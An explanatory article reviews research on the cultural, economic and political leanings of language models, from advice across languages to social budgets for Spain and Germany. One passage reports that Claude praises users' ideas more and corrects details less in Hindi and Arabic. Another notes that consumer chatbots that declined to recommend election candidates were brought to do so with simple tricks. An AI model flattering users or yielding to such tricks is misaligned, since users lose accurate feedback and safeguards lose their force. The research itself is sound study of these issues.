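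Ai2, the American non-profit that develops the OLMo models, publishes versions from the middle of post-training, which makes it possible to see which steps changed the answers. Most of the change came in supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In one OLMo-2 model, this step raised mentions of the United States from 97 to 520 and lowered evenness from 0.84 to 0.63. Later steps had much less effect. In an OLMo-3 model, the jump was in mentions of Japan instead, from 35 to 395, although the base version gave no usable answer to almost half of the questions.

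These results suggest that the example answers matter more than the raters' preferences, at least in determining which country a model chooses. The comparison is imperfect because base models can't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers had to show them sample questions and answers in which the reply began by choosing a country. They discarded any answer that repeated a country from the samples. When they gave the finished OLMo models the same prompt, the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained, so the prompt is unlikely to explain all of it.

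### When the user names a country

A model's answer to an Indian user can use an Indian example and still reflect someone else's values. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this with ten requests for personal advice that he wrote. Each describes a conflict between a person's own wishes and those of family, community or a superior, and ends with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while the parents are growing old.

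He put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under four conditions:

1. in English, with no country label
2. in the local language, with no label
3. in the local language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
4. in English, with the same sentence

The third and fourth conditions name the same country and differ only in language, so a difference between their answers should come from the language. The second and third use the same language and differ only in the label. The models answered once under the first condition, as the American baseline, and under each of the other three for nine more countries, which gave 840 answers.

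Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist, putting the person's own choices first), with 3 as balanced. The average score for the American baseline was 4.23. The other averages were:

| User's country | Local language, no label | Local language, with label | English, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
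| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

In English prompts, naming the country made the advice more collectivist than the baseline for every country except Germany, where it became more individualist. Writing in Hindi without naming a country shifted the advice almost as much as saying "I am from India" in English. Doing the same in Spanish shifted it much less than naming Mexico did, perhaps because a Spanish speaker could be from any of some twenty countries. Even so, the advice stayed fairly individualist for everyone except Indians, for whom it came close to the middle of the scale.

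The judges knew which country each person came from, so they may have read some of the difference into the answers. The Nigerian prompts allow a rough check. Without a label, they were the same English text as the American baseline, and the scores were almost the same (4.17 and 4.23) even though the judges were told different countries. This is some evidence against such bias, but it covers only one country. The two judges also agreed only moderately (correlation 0.58), and no people from the ten countries scored any answers.

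It is also hard to tell how much of the individualism comes from Western values. The woman in the career dilemma says she does not want to stop working. An adviser who sides with the person asking will score as individualist on nearly all of these dilemmas, wherever the adviser's values come from. A researcher could separate the effect of Western values from that of siding with the asker by having the husband or the ageing parents ask the question.

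### What the Japan result rests on

Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with what people in each country believe. He matched each dilemma to a question from the World Values Survey and converted the country's average answer, x, to the same 1-to-5 scale with the formula 1 + 4 × (x − lowest possible answer) / (highest − lowest). He then subtracted the survey score from the advice score, so a positive result means the model's advice was more individualist than the population's survey answers.

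The gap averaged +0.76 and was largest for Nigeria, at +1.85. India's was +0.82, and only Japan's was negative, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models treated Japanese users according to an old stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, although surveys show they are quite individualist.

But the study matched most of its dilemmas to the wrong survey questions, according to the World Values Survey's (2023) list of questions for Japan. The study says question 45 is about divorce, but it asks whether greater respect for authority would be good. Question 31 is supposed to be about obedience, but it asks whether men make better business executives than women. Questions 71 and 75 are supposed to be about authority and women's roles, but they ask how much confidence people have in the government and in universities. Only question 6, on the importance of religion, matches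 the study's description.

The scores fit the questions actually asked better than they fit the study's labels. China, for example, gets the most collectivist score possible on the "authority" question, which makes sense if the question measures confidence in the government. Because of this mismatch, the study compares advice about whether to question a doctor with how much people trust their government, and advice about a wife's career with how much they trust universities. We can therefore learn very little from the overall gap of +0.76 or the differences between topics.

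Japan's "divorce" score of 5.00, the highest possible, contributes to the negative gap. The score comes from the World Values Survey, in which 80.6% of Japanese respondents said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing. By the study's formula, that result would give only about 4.6, which suggests that the study stretched the scale so that the most extreme countries got 1 and 5. The advice for Japanese users scored between 3.5 and 3.9, which is still on the individualist side, and it counts as "too collectivist" only because Japan's survey score is so high.

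Some evidence of a stereotype doesn't depend on the faulty comparison. Adding "I am from Japan" to an English prompt lowered the score from 4.23 to 3.50, as much as naming China or Mexico did. The models evidently associated Japan with giving more weight to family and superiors. Japanese survey answers on respect for authority don't fit that stereotype well, although a question about society in general doesn't show what advice a Japanese person would want about a marriage or a job abroad.

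### Does the language or the label matter more?

When Jeripity Venkata kept the label and changed only the language, the effects were small and differed by model. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. Neither Claude's result nor Gemini's is secure after correcting for the three comparisons he made. He also translated the prompts with Google Translate, which can change their tone.

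For this kind of advice, naming the country usually matters more than changing the language, as it did in the survey experiments with cultural prompting. But language can matter more when the model writes a text itself. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) reports that eight models followed national patterns when asked about them directly but favoured male protagonists when they produced media. On a scale from −2 to +2, the largest shift towards men was 0.37 points (for Kenya) when English prompts named a country in the Global South, and 1.36 points (in Hindi) when the prompts were in local languages. A company that tests its model only in English, with a line saying that the user is Indian, could therefore miss most of the shift that users writing in Hindi would see.

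*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for advice about relationships with other people. It compared the tone of answers to 600 questions in 12 languages, including how tentative, emotional and positive they were. Giving the model a local persona did not have the same effect as having it write in the local language, and the size of the effects varied a good deal between models.

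The model's origin can also affect how well these cues work. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* reports that models moved away from American survey answers when they were prompted in Chinese and when they were told they were from China. On a questionnaire about moral principles, both cues worked better when they pointed to the model's home country. For example, a Chinese model moved towards Chinese respondents more easily than an American model did.

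Even naming a country and writing in its language may not bring out the full differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with a survey of how appropriate people in 90 societies find various everyday behaviours. When the prompts were in English and named the society, the models made the societies look more alike than they are. The researchers repeated part of the test in local languages for 16 societies, and every model still underestimated the variation.

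### The same question in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) ran the best-known experiment on language alone, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. They gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in English and in Chinese. Some measured social orientation, which is independent if people see themselves mainly as separate individuals and interdependent if they see themselves mainly through their relationships. Others measured cognitive style, which is analytic if people concentrate on an object and its properties and holistic if they pay more attention to the object's surroundings.

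GPT's answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese, and more independent and analytic in English. MIT Sloan describes the first pattern as common in China and the second as common in the United States. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same shift. This suggests that language had an effect of its own, because if only the developer's home country mattered, each model should have followed that country's pattern in both languages.

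In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) dispute the finding. Even if the shift is real, a model's answers can become more interdependent in Chinese and still be far from what Chinese people would say. Similarly, in Vicario and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini's moral judgements changed with the language but often differed from local opinion.

### Claude in twenty languages

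All of these experiments use questions that researchers wrote. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) instead uses 309,815 real conversations, sampled equally from three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. It includes only conversations in which the user asked for something subjective, such as feedback or advice. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

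The researchers started from 3,307 values that an earlier Anthropic study had found in Claude's answers and grouped them into 339. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then went through each conversation and marked every one of the 339 as present or absent. A statistical method similar to the one behind the World Values Survey's map looked for values that tend to occur together. "Encouragement", for example, often appears with "positivity" and seldom with "accuracy". This produced four axes:

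| Axis | What it contrasts | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | Going along with what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm | Arabic; English |
| Warmth and rigour | Encouragement and care, or accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth and brevity | Explaining fully, or doing only what the user asked | English; Arabic |
| Candour and execution | Showing uncertainty and admitting errors, or giving a polished, confident result | Dutch; Indonesian |

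Claude's responses differed most between languages on warmth and rigour, and on candour and execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite and playful and more often praised the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and who might come away with different ideas of how good it is.

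People may use Claude for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked for emotional support more often, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it treated every request alike. The researchers therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. According to The Decoder, the four axes capture about 15% of the remaining variation. This figure measures how well four numbers summarise hundreds of values, not how much of Claude's behaviour language accounts for. The other 85% may include differences between languages that the axes miss.

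The labels are another weak point, because a Claude model assigned them and might rate the same tone differently in Arabic and in English. Anthropic checked this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some bias. The ends of two axes are also not opposites, because an answer can be both deep and brief, or both candid and polished.

For users outside the United States, the study's larger gap is that it covers languages, not countries. Conversations in English may come from Texas, Lagos or Delhi, and those in Arabic from Morocco or Iraq. The axes also describe an answer's manner more than its politics. A warm answer about the minimum wage and a rigorous one could both assume American law, or both describe Danish law correctly. But manner still affects what people learn. If Claude corrects details less often in Arabic, an Arabic speaker with a mistaken idea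 about a law or policy may be more likely to keep it.

Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training may produce the intended behaviour more reliably in languages with more data, or that some languages contain more professional writing than others. It is also not sure how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may be following each language's conventions of politeness, which many users would want, or it may be giving some users less criticism than they need. In its written principles for Claude, the company asks for warmth, caution and honesty without specifying whether the balance should change with the language. Anthropic proposes asking speakers of different languages what they want.

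## What models assume about markets and the state

Most results point away from the free-market lean that chatbots might be expected to pick up from so much American text, such as assuming that regulation reduces employment or that public programmes waste money. Researchers have asked models to predict the effects of policies, divide goods between people and answer questions written for American voters. Several of the findings against a free-market lean, however, rely on American evidence or on an American idea of left and right.

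### Predicting what a policy does

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on cause and effect in economics. It used the 10,490 published findings that most of the same team had collected for *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025). Each entry gives a cause (often a policy), an outcome, a short description of the setting and the direction of the effect (positive, negative, not significant or mixed). The model has to predict the direction from the other three.

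One entry describes a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, which matches the New Jersey increase that Card and Krueger studied. People who trust markets expect such a rise to reduce employment because it makes workers more expensive. People who favour government intervention expect employment to stay steady or even grow, partly because better-paid workers spend more.

Lee and colleagues used four models (GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok) to identify the findings on which these two outlooks disagree. They showed each model every finding without its result and had it predict which direction supporters of each outlook would expect. They took the majority answer for each outlook and called a finding contested if the two majorities differed, which left 1,056 findings. The published result matched one of the two expectations in 878 of these, the intervention side's in 507 and the market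 side's in 371.

Suppose the majority answer about the minimum wage's effect on employment was "positive" for the intervention side and "negative" for the market side. If the study found that employment rose, the item is one of the 507, and if it found that employment fell, the item is one of the 371. If the study found no significant effect, neither side was right and the item is excluded from the comparison.

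The main measure is the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = (% correct when the evidence favours intervention) − (% correct when the evidence favours the market)

GPT-5.2, for example, got 74.4% of the first group right and 64.2% of the second, a gap of 10.2 points. A model with free-market assumptions should have a negative gap, because it would do better on the second group, whose findings confirm those assumptions.

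The gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models. It averaged 8.5 points for closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and 14.2 points for open models, which anyone can download. The table shows a selection, including all three exceptions.

| Model | Correct when evidence favours intervention | Correct when evidence favours the market | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 |
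| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 58.0% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Grok 3 | 75.7% | 66.6% | +9.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |

With this many questions, chance alone could move one model's gap by about six points either way, so the two Claude models are better described as balanced than as pro-market. The more recent models in the study generally had smaller gaps, and companies have released newer ones since.

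The gap was largest in health care (20.2 points) and in welfare and redistribution (14.7 points). It was 1.0 point in trade, though that group contained only 38 findings.

### Is the gap ideological?

Lee and colleagues checked whether findings that favour the market are simply harder to predict. They had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of all 878 items from 1 to 5, then matched items from the two groups that had the same rating and came from the same field of economics, which gave 352 pairs. The average gap across all 20 models shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and it stayed positive for the same 17 models.

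GPT-5-mini was given the correct answers when it rated the items' difficulty, and it was also one of the models tested, with a gap of 9.7 points. If it treated pro-market results as unlikely, it probably rated those items as harder than they are. That would have made the matched gap look smaller than it is, so this flaw is unlikely to have produced the result.

Language models also labelled which findings were contested and what each side would expect. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of these labels and accepted 94% and 98% of them. But they only approved or rejected existing labels, which is easier than choosing them independently. The labelling models also had each paper's title, so they may sometimes have recalled its result.

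The labels also follow the American political divide. The labelling models' instructions used "economic liberal" for the intervention view and "economic conservative" for the market view, but in much of Europe an economic liberal wants *less* intervention. The instructions defined both terms, so the models probably understood them, but neither term covers the Danish view that unions and employers should set wages without the state.

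A bigger problem is that 57.7% of the published findings favour intervention and 42.3% favour the market. Someone with no ideological leaning who knew only this split, and so guessed "intervention" at random 57.7% of the time, would be right about 57.7% of the findings that favour intervention and 42.3% of those that favour the market, a gap of 15.4 points.

The models had far more knowledge to draw on than this imaginary guesser, but they may have followed the same pattern when unsure. When they chose one of the two expected directions, they chose the intervention side 59.5% of the time, barely above that side's share in the literature.

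A second measure in the study helps separate the two explanations. It is the number of wrong answers that lean towards intervention minus the number that lean towards the market, divided by all wrong answers. The imaginary guesser would make about 214 errors in each direction and score zero. The closed models averaged +2.3% and the open models +7.3%, so both groups lean towards intervention beyond what the literature explains, but the closed models do so only slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −10.2%, meaning its errors leaned towards the market.

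Some of the gap comes from pretraining. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models already had gaps before they were trained to behave as assistants. Afterwards, one gap had grown from 9.9 to 20.3 points and the other from 11.5 to 16.4. The study is therefore good evidence that these models do not assume that markets work best, but weaker evidence that they have an ideological preference for the state.

Two other studies also found no free-market lean. In *Left Leaning Models* (2025), a model judged policies such as tax changes and trade liberalisation while the researcher varied their predicted effects. Unemployment, inequality, financial stability and environmental harm affected its judgements more than growth, inflation and government debt did. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that models favour a larger welfare state and oppose "liberal economic policy",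 which here has its European meaning of freer markets.

### Whose economies the findings describe

Lee and colleagues did not compare countries, so their results cannot show whether models understand the American economy better than the Danish or the Indian one. This limit matters because all the findings they used come from working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation, that later appeared in five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. Lee and colleagues warn that this selection may overrepresent influential research in English.

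It probably also overrepresents research about the United States. *U.S. and Them* (Das, Do and colleagues, 2009) found that, among 76,046 empirical economics papers, those about the United States were far more likely to appear in the top five journals. Laslier (2018) found that 60% of the 2014 articles with a national focus in three of those journals used American data. Authorship is concentrated as well, with Harvard, MIT and Chicago still at the centre of the field between 2000 and 2024, according to Galofré-Vilà's *Network analysis of "top-five" economics journals*. *The Global Distribution of Authorship in Economics Journals* (Aigner, Greenspon and Rodrik, 2021) finds that Western and Northern Europeans have gained ground in economics journals generally, but that authors based in low-income countries remain very rare.

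This could matter most in health care, where the accuracy gap was largest. Many Americans have lacked health insurance, so American economists can measure what happens when a public programme covers people who had none. Nobody can run that study in Britain today, because everyone there already has cover. A model may learn from the American studies that public health programmes bring large benefits. That may be true in the United States, but the studies don't show whether Britain would gain from spending more. A lean towards intervention can therefore reflect American framing too.

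Lee and colleagues tested whether models can tell when a finding applies in another setting. They paired each of 415 findings with a related finding from a different setting, showed the models the first result and asked them to predict the second. One pair consisted of a field experiment on insurance subsidies in Jiangxi province, China, and a study of a subsidised insurance exchange in Massachusetts.

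On the 124 pairs where the two results differed, 19 models averaged 55.8% accuracy without the first result and 44.3% with it, so evidence from elsewhere misled them. Where the two results agreed, including the first one raised accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on the pairs that differed, well above the average. Many pairs also differ in period or population, so this is not purely a test of countries, but applying New Jersey's minimum-wage results to Sweden would be the same kind of mistake.

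### Dividing goods between people

A model can predict that public programmes will work and still give little weight to equality. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) studied how four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) divide things between people. They took ten problems from a 2007 study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, in which people had to find the fairest division, and gave each model each problem 100 times.

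In one problem, three people have to share three goods and 5 units of money. How much each person values each good is given as a number.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Giving good 1 to A, good 2 to B and good 3 to C produces values of 45, 40 and 45. If B also gets the money, everyone ends up with 45, for a total of 135. Giving each good to whoever values it most raises the total to 140, including the money, but C then gets two goods, worth 95, and A gets none.

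In the 2007 study, 55.1% of people chose the equal division. GPT-4o chose it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and Claude and Llama never did. In another problem, which had no money to even out the shares, 32.6% of people chose a perfectly equal division. GPT-4o did so in one of its 100 answers, and the other three models never did. Over all ten problems, the models chose efficient divisions more often than people did, even when the shares were very unequal. A division is efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing.

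This looks like the free-market lean that the causal study did not find. However, the models may have missed the equal division because they could not compute it. Their explanations show that they often assigned the goods one at a time, each to someone who valued it highly. That method tends to produce a high total but seldom an equal division, because finding one requires comparing whole combinations.

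When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of ready-made divisions to choose from in five problems, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in each, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Gemini and Llama still chose it in less than 2% of cases, so their preference for efficiency seems real. Current models calculate much better than these, and might find the equal divisions without a list.

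The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the causal study, models judge what happened after a policy, while in the division problems they decide who should get what. GPT-4o was tested on both. It was 13.6 points more accurate in the causal study when the evidence favoured intervention, and it usually did not choose equal divisions unless they were listed. Favouring a larger total also does not imply trust in markets, since a central planner could divide the goods by the same rule.

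The models' first answers resemble an exercise in an economics textbook more than the choices of either Americans or Norwegians. Most Americans in the experiment by Almås and colleagues split a lottery winner's $6 equally, even when doing so shrank the total. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how models divide a public budget between needs such as pensions and housing in Spain and Germany.

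### Democrats by American standards

The Economist's June 2026 article, which placed 25 models on the World Values Survey's map, also tested their politics. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a Why Evolution Is True blog post that quotes the article at length, describes the method. The journalists asked the models questions in English from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate. They then placed the models on an economic and a social scale, adapting a method by the political scientist Lee Drutman.

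The article concluded that "in American terms, AI models are Democrats." Every model was closer to Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to Donald Trump's. The Grok models were nearer the centre on economics but as liberal as the rest on social questions, except for DeepSeek V3.2, the only socially conservative model.

A later test gave a different result for Grok. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Ukrainian news report *Грок обирає республіканців,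 а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) notes that the consumer apps refused to answer, though the study's leader could get similar recommendations from them with simple tricks. Grok may still give moderate answers on economic questions, since choosing a candidate is different from taking a position on taxes.

Drutman's scales measure left and right in American terms, which matters a great deal for users outside the United States. In Voter Study Group's *Political Divisions in 2016 and Beyond* (2017), he scored each answer from −1 (a traditional left position) to 1 (a traditional right position) and averaged the scores. The economic questions included whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, whether the government regulates business too much or too little, and how important Social Security (the American public pension) and Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for older people) are to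 the respondent.

Several of these questions ask whether current policy should change, so the answers depend on where a country starts. A Dane who is content with Denmark as it is would say no to higher taxes on the wealthy, because they already pay a lot, and score 1. She would say the amount of regulation is about right and score 0. Her average of 0.5 would put her well to the right of centre, although she is happy with taxes far higher than American Democrats propose. A Danish trade unionist who opposes a legal minimum wage in order to protect unions' bargaining power would also land on the American right.

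Other questions produce the opposite error. Opposition to government-provided health care helps define two of the groups of Trump voters that the Voter Study Group identified, so a model that supports public health care scores further left on an American scale. In Britain, supporters of all the main parties back a tax-funded health service, so the same answer gives almost no indication of party. Likewise, a model that says unions should negotiate most people's pay sounds left-wing in the United States, but many employers in Denmark or Sweden would agree with it. Some public provision has support from both sides even in the United States, where Drutman found that both Trump and Clinton voters considered Social Security and Medicare important.

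The Economist's result is therefore compatible with quite different positions in other countries. A model whose answers favour somewhat higher taxes and wider health cover than the United States has now is close to the Democrats. If its answers favoured those same levels of taxes and cover in Norway, they would amount to a proposal for deep cuts. To find out whether they would, researchers would have to ask the model about Norway, using questions that divide Norwegians.

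Models also make errors when they match users' views to parties abroad. During Japan's election in February 2026, five models from three companies recommended the Japanese Communist Party to most voters with left-leaning positions, according to Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026). The researchers attribute this to the sources the models could access. If they are right, such advice is a poor guide to a model's own leanings.

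### Do the very rich deserve their success?

The Economist also asked models whether "people who become very rich usually deserve their success", and Why Evolution Is True reproduces four of the replies:

| Model | Reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Mostly agrees | The top 0.1% create exceptional value for others |
| ChatGPT | Partly agrees | Wealth is sometimes a poor measure of merit |
| Claude | Partially disagrees | Connections, inheritance and luck play a large part |
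| DeepSeek | Disagrees | Many of the very rich inherited their fortunes |

The three American models give different answers, so there is no single American position here for a chatbot to have learned. If the 60-country experiment is a guide, DeepSeek's answers don't reflect Chinese public opinion either, because Chinese participants left more inequality in place than those from any other country.

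Part of the disagreement is about facts that differ between countries. Many of Germany's largest fortunes are family firms that have passed through several generations. Nearly all of China's were made after market reforms began in 1978, so far fewer of its very rich people can have inherited their money. DeepSeek's reason therefore fits Germany better than China, where its developers work. None of the quoted replies mentions a country, so a reader can't tell which country's rich people they describe.

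## Dividing a social budget for Spain and Germany

A model's advice on economic policy needs to fit the welfare system of the user's country. Spain and Germany both have large welfare systems, but Spain spends a bigger share of its social spending on pensions and a smaller share on families. For *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Claudia Benavides Cantos and Eduardo Garrido-Merchán of the Universidad Pontificia Comillas in Madrid had four models draw up a social budget for each country.

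They ran the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, and told each model that it was "a public policy expert". The prompt gave the total to spend and described the country's main problems:

- **Spain** ($390 billion, about 26% of GDP): youth unemployment of about 28%, a housing crisis, an ageing population, underfunded long-term care, regional inequality and rural depopulation
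- **Germany** ($1.2 trillion, about 28% of GDP): an ageing population, the integration of more than two million refugees, the cost of the energy transition, housing shortages in large cities and the economic divide between east and west

The models had to divide the money among 72 budget lines in twelve areas: education, health, housing, employment, gender equality, families, pensions, social inclusion, community life, justice, the environment and migration. The percentages had to add up to 100, and the models had to justify each line in one or two sentences. Each model did this six times per country, which gave 48 budgets.

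### Small pensions, large housing budgets

The researchers compared the models' budgets with a reference based on EU and OECD statistics (the OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries). In the reference, pensions get 40–45% of social spending, health 25–30% and housing 1–3%. On average, the models gave pensions 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. They gave housing 8.7% and 8.2%, about four times its share in the reference, and employment about twice its share.

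| Model | Pensions in Spain | Pensions in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok-4 | about 11% | about 15% |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 8.0% |

(Grok's Spanish figure follows from the average of the four models.)

Spain's public pensions cost about 12.6% of GDP, or $189 billion using the prompt's figures. GPT-4o's budget would give them $31 billion, a cut of more than 80%, and even Claude's would cut them by almost half. Such proposals could matter even as drafts, because people who consult a biased model tend to shift their own budget choices towards its bias.

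Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán attribute the pattern to the training data. They think the models reflect public debate, which focuses more on housing and youth unemployment than on pensions, although pensions cost far more.

### What the budgets and the reference include

The models' pension shares are not directly comparable with the reference, because the models divided their budget among more areas. Their twelve areas include education and justice, which OECD social spending excludes. Eustat's *Expenditure on social benefits by functions and country (% horizontal). 2023* (2025), a table from the Basque statistics office, also excludes both, so its shares add up to 100% without them.

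Yet the total in the prompt was roughly what Spain spends on social benefits alone. According to Eustat, pensions and health care made up 79% of that spending in 2023. A model that kept both at their actual level would have had about a fifth of the total left for ten other areas, including schools and courts.

The pension share depends heavily on the total used. Eurostat's *Government expenditure on social protection* (2025) puts old-age and survivors' pensions in the EU at 11.8% of GDP in 2023, which is about 24% of all government spending. In the Basque table, they make up 47% of social benefits.

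A fairer comparison uses only the five areas that have a figure in both the models' budgets and the reference, and rescales each set to 100%. The models' shares for these areas add up to 59.7%, so the pension share becomes 15.3 / 59.7, or 26%. The reference shares add up to 86.5%, so the pension share becomes 42.5 / 86.5, or 49%. The table uses the study's averages (the Spanish average where there is one for each country) and the midpoints of its reference ranges. The last column rescales Spain's actual spending in the same way.

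| Area | Models | Reference | Models, rescaled | Reference, rescaled | Spain in 2023, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% | 55% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% | 31% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% | 7% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2.0% | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| Families | 5.9% | 9.0% | 10% | 10% | 6% |

The study reports that the models also gave too little to health and families, but these gaps almost disappear after rescaling. The models still give pensions only about half their reference share, though the gap looked closer to a factor of three in the original comparison.

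The excess in housing and employment becomes larger, though part of it may come from differences in definition. The reference figure for employment covers only unemployment, while the models' area covers the whole labour market. Our World in Data's breakdown of the OECD figures lists programmes that help people find work separately from unemployment. Eurostat likewise lists housing and community affairs separately from social protection. The models probably favour housing, but these figures can't show by how much.

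### How the prompt may have shaped the budgets

The training data may not be the main cause. The prompt mentioned housing problems in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain, so a model could have given these areas more money simply because they were mentioned. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt also mentioned ageing in both countries and pensions still got little.

The list of budget lines may have mattered more, since it had seven lines for housing and only five for pensions. A model that gave all 72 lines the same amount would put 9.7% of the money into housing and 6.9% into pensions. The models' average for housing was slightly below 9.7%, and GPT-4o's share for pensions was only about one percentage point above 6.9%. If the list had included a single line for housing and several more for different kinds of pension, the same models might have produced quite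 different budgets.

With 72 lines in the budget, the average line gets only 1.4%, which also affects another of the study's findings. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report that lines such as the care of unaccompanied minors and the integration of ethnic minorities never got more than about 1%, and they see this as a sign of bias. To find out how much of the low shares comes from training, researchers would have to repeat the task without the description of problems and with the lines grouped differently.

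The study also treats any departure from actual spending as a distortion, although it asked the models to propose a budget. A Spanish government could reasonably want to spend far more on housing than it does now. Cutting pensions in half is harder to defend, since retired people depend on them and the state has promised to pay. But the budgets don't show whether a model didn't know what Spain spends or knew and preferred something else. Asking each model what Spain spends now, and then what it should spend, would distinguish these cases.

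Because the total was fixed, the budgets also can't show how large a welfare state the models would choose. They are therefore not evidence for or against the lean towards government intervention that other researchers found in models' economic predictions.

### Did the models tell Spain from Germany?

GPT-4o and DeepSeek each produced nearly the same budget for Spain and Germany. Claude changed its budget the most, giving more to pensions than to health in Spain (25.6% and 22.4%) and more to health than to pensions in Germany (25.7% and 19.7%).

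Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that no model reproduced the differences between the two welfare systems. They could not really test this, because they used the same reference for both countries on the grounds that European countries spend in similar ways. Eustat's figures show clear differences:

| Share of social benefits, 2023 | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions (old age and survivors) | 50.7% | 41.6% |
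| Health | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| Families | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| Unemployment | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Housing | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Claude's pension share was 5.9 points lower for Germany than for Spain, while the real share was 9.1 points lower. Its health share was 3.3 points higher for Germany, while the real share was 4.7 points higher. Both differences were in the right direction, but Claude's pension shares were far below the real ones in both countries. Grok's pension share seems to have moved in the wrong direction, from about 11% for Spain to about 15% for Germany.

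This is modest evidence that Claude knew something about the two systems. However, only the Spanish prompt mentioned long-term care, and Claude may have been responding to that. Claude was also less consistent about Germany, with pension shares ranging from 15% to 26% over the six runs.

### American and Chinese models

Claude and DeepSeek were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain and 0.97 for Germany. GPT-4o was the least like the others (0.80 with Claude and 0.76 with DeepSeek for Spain). The researchers had expected the three American models to resemble one another and DeepSeek to differ from them. The results are evidence against a simple divide between American and Chinese models, though only one Chinese model was tested.

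The correlation of 0.99 shows that Claude and DeepSeek put most money into the same lines, but it ignores differences in the overall level, so the two budgets could still differ. Claude gave Spanish pensions 9 points more than DeepSeek did, and in the researchers' tests, the two were one of the most divergent pairs on pensions.

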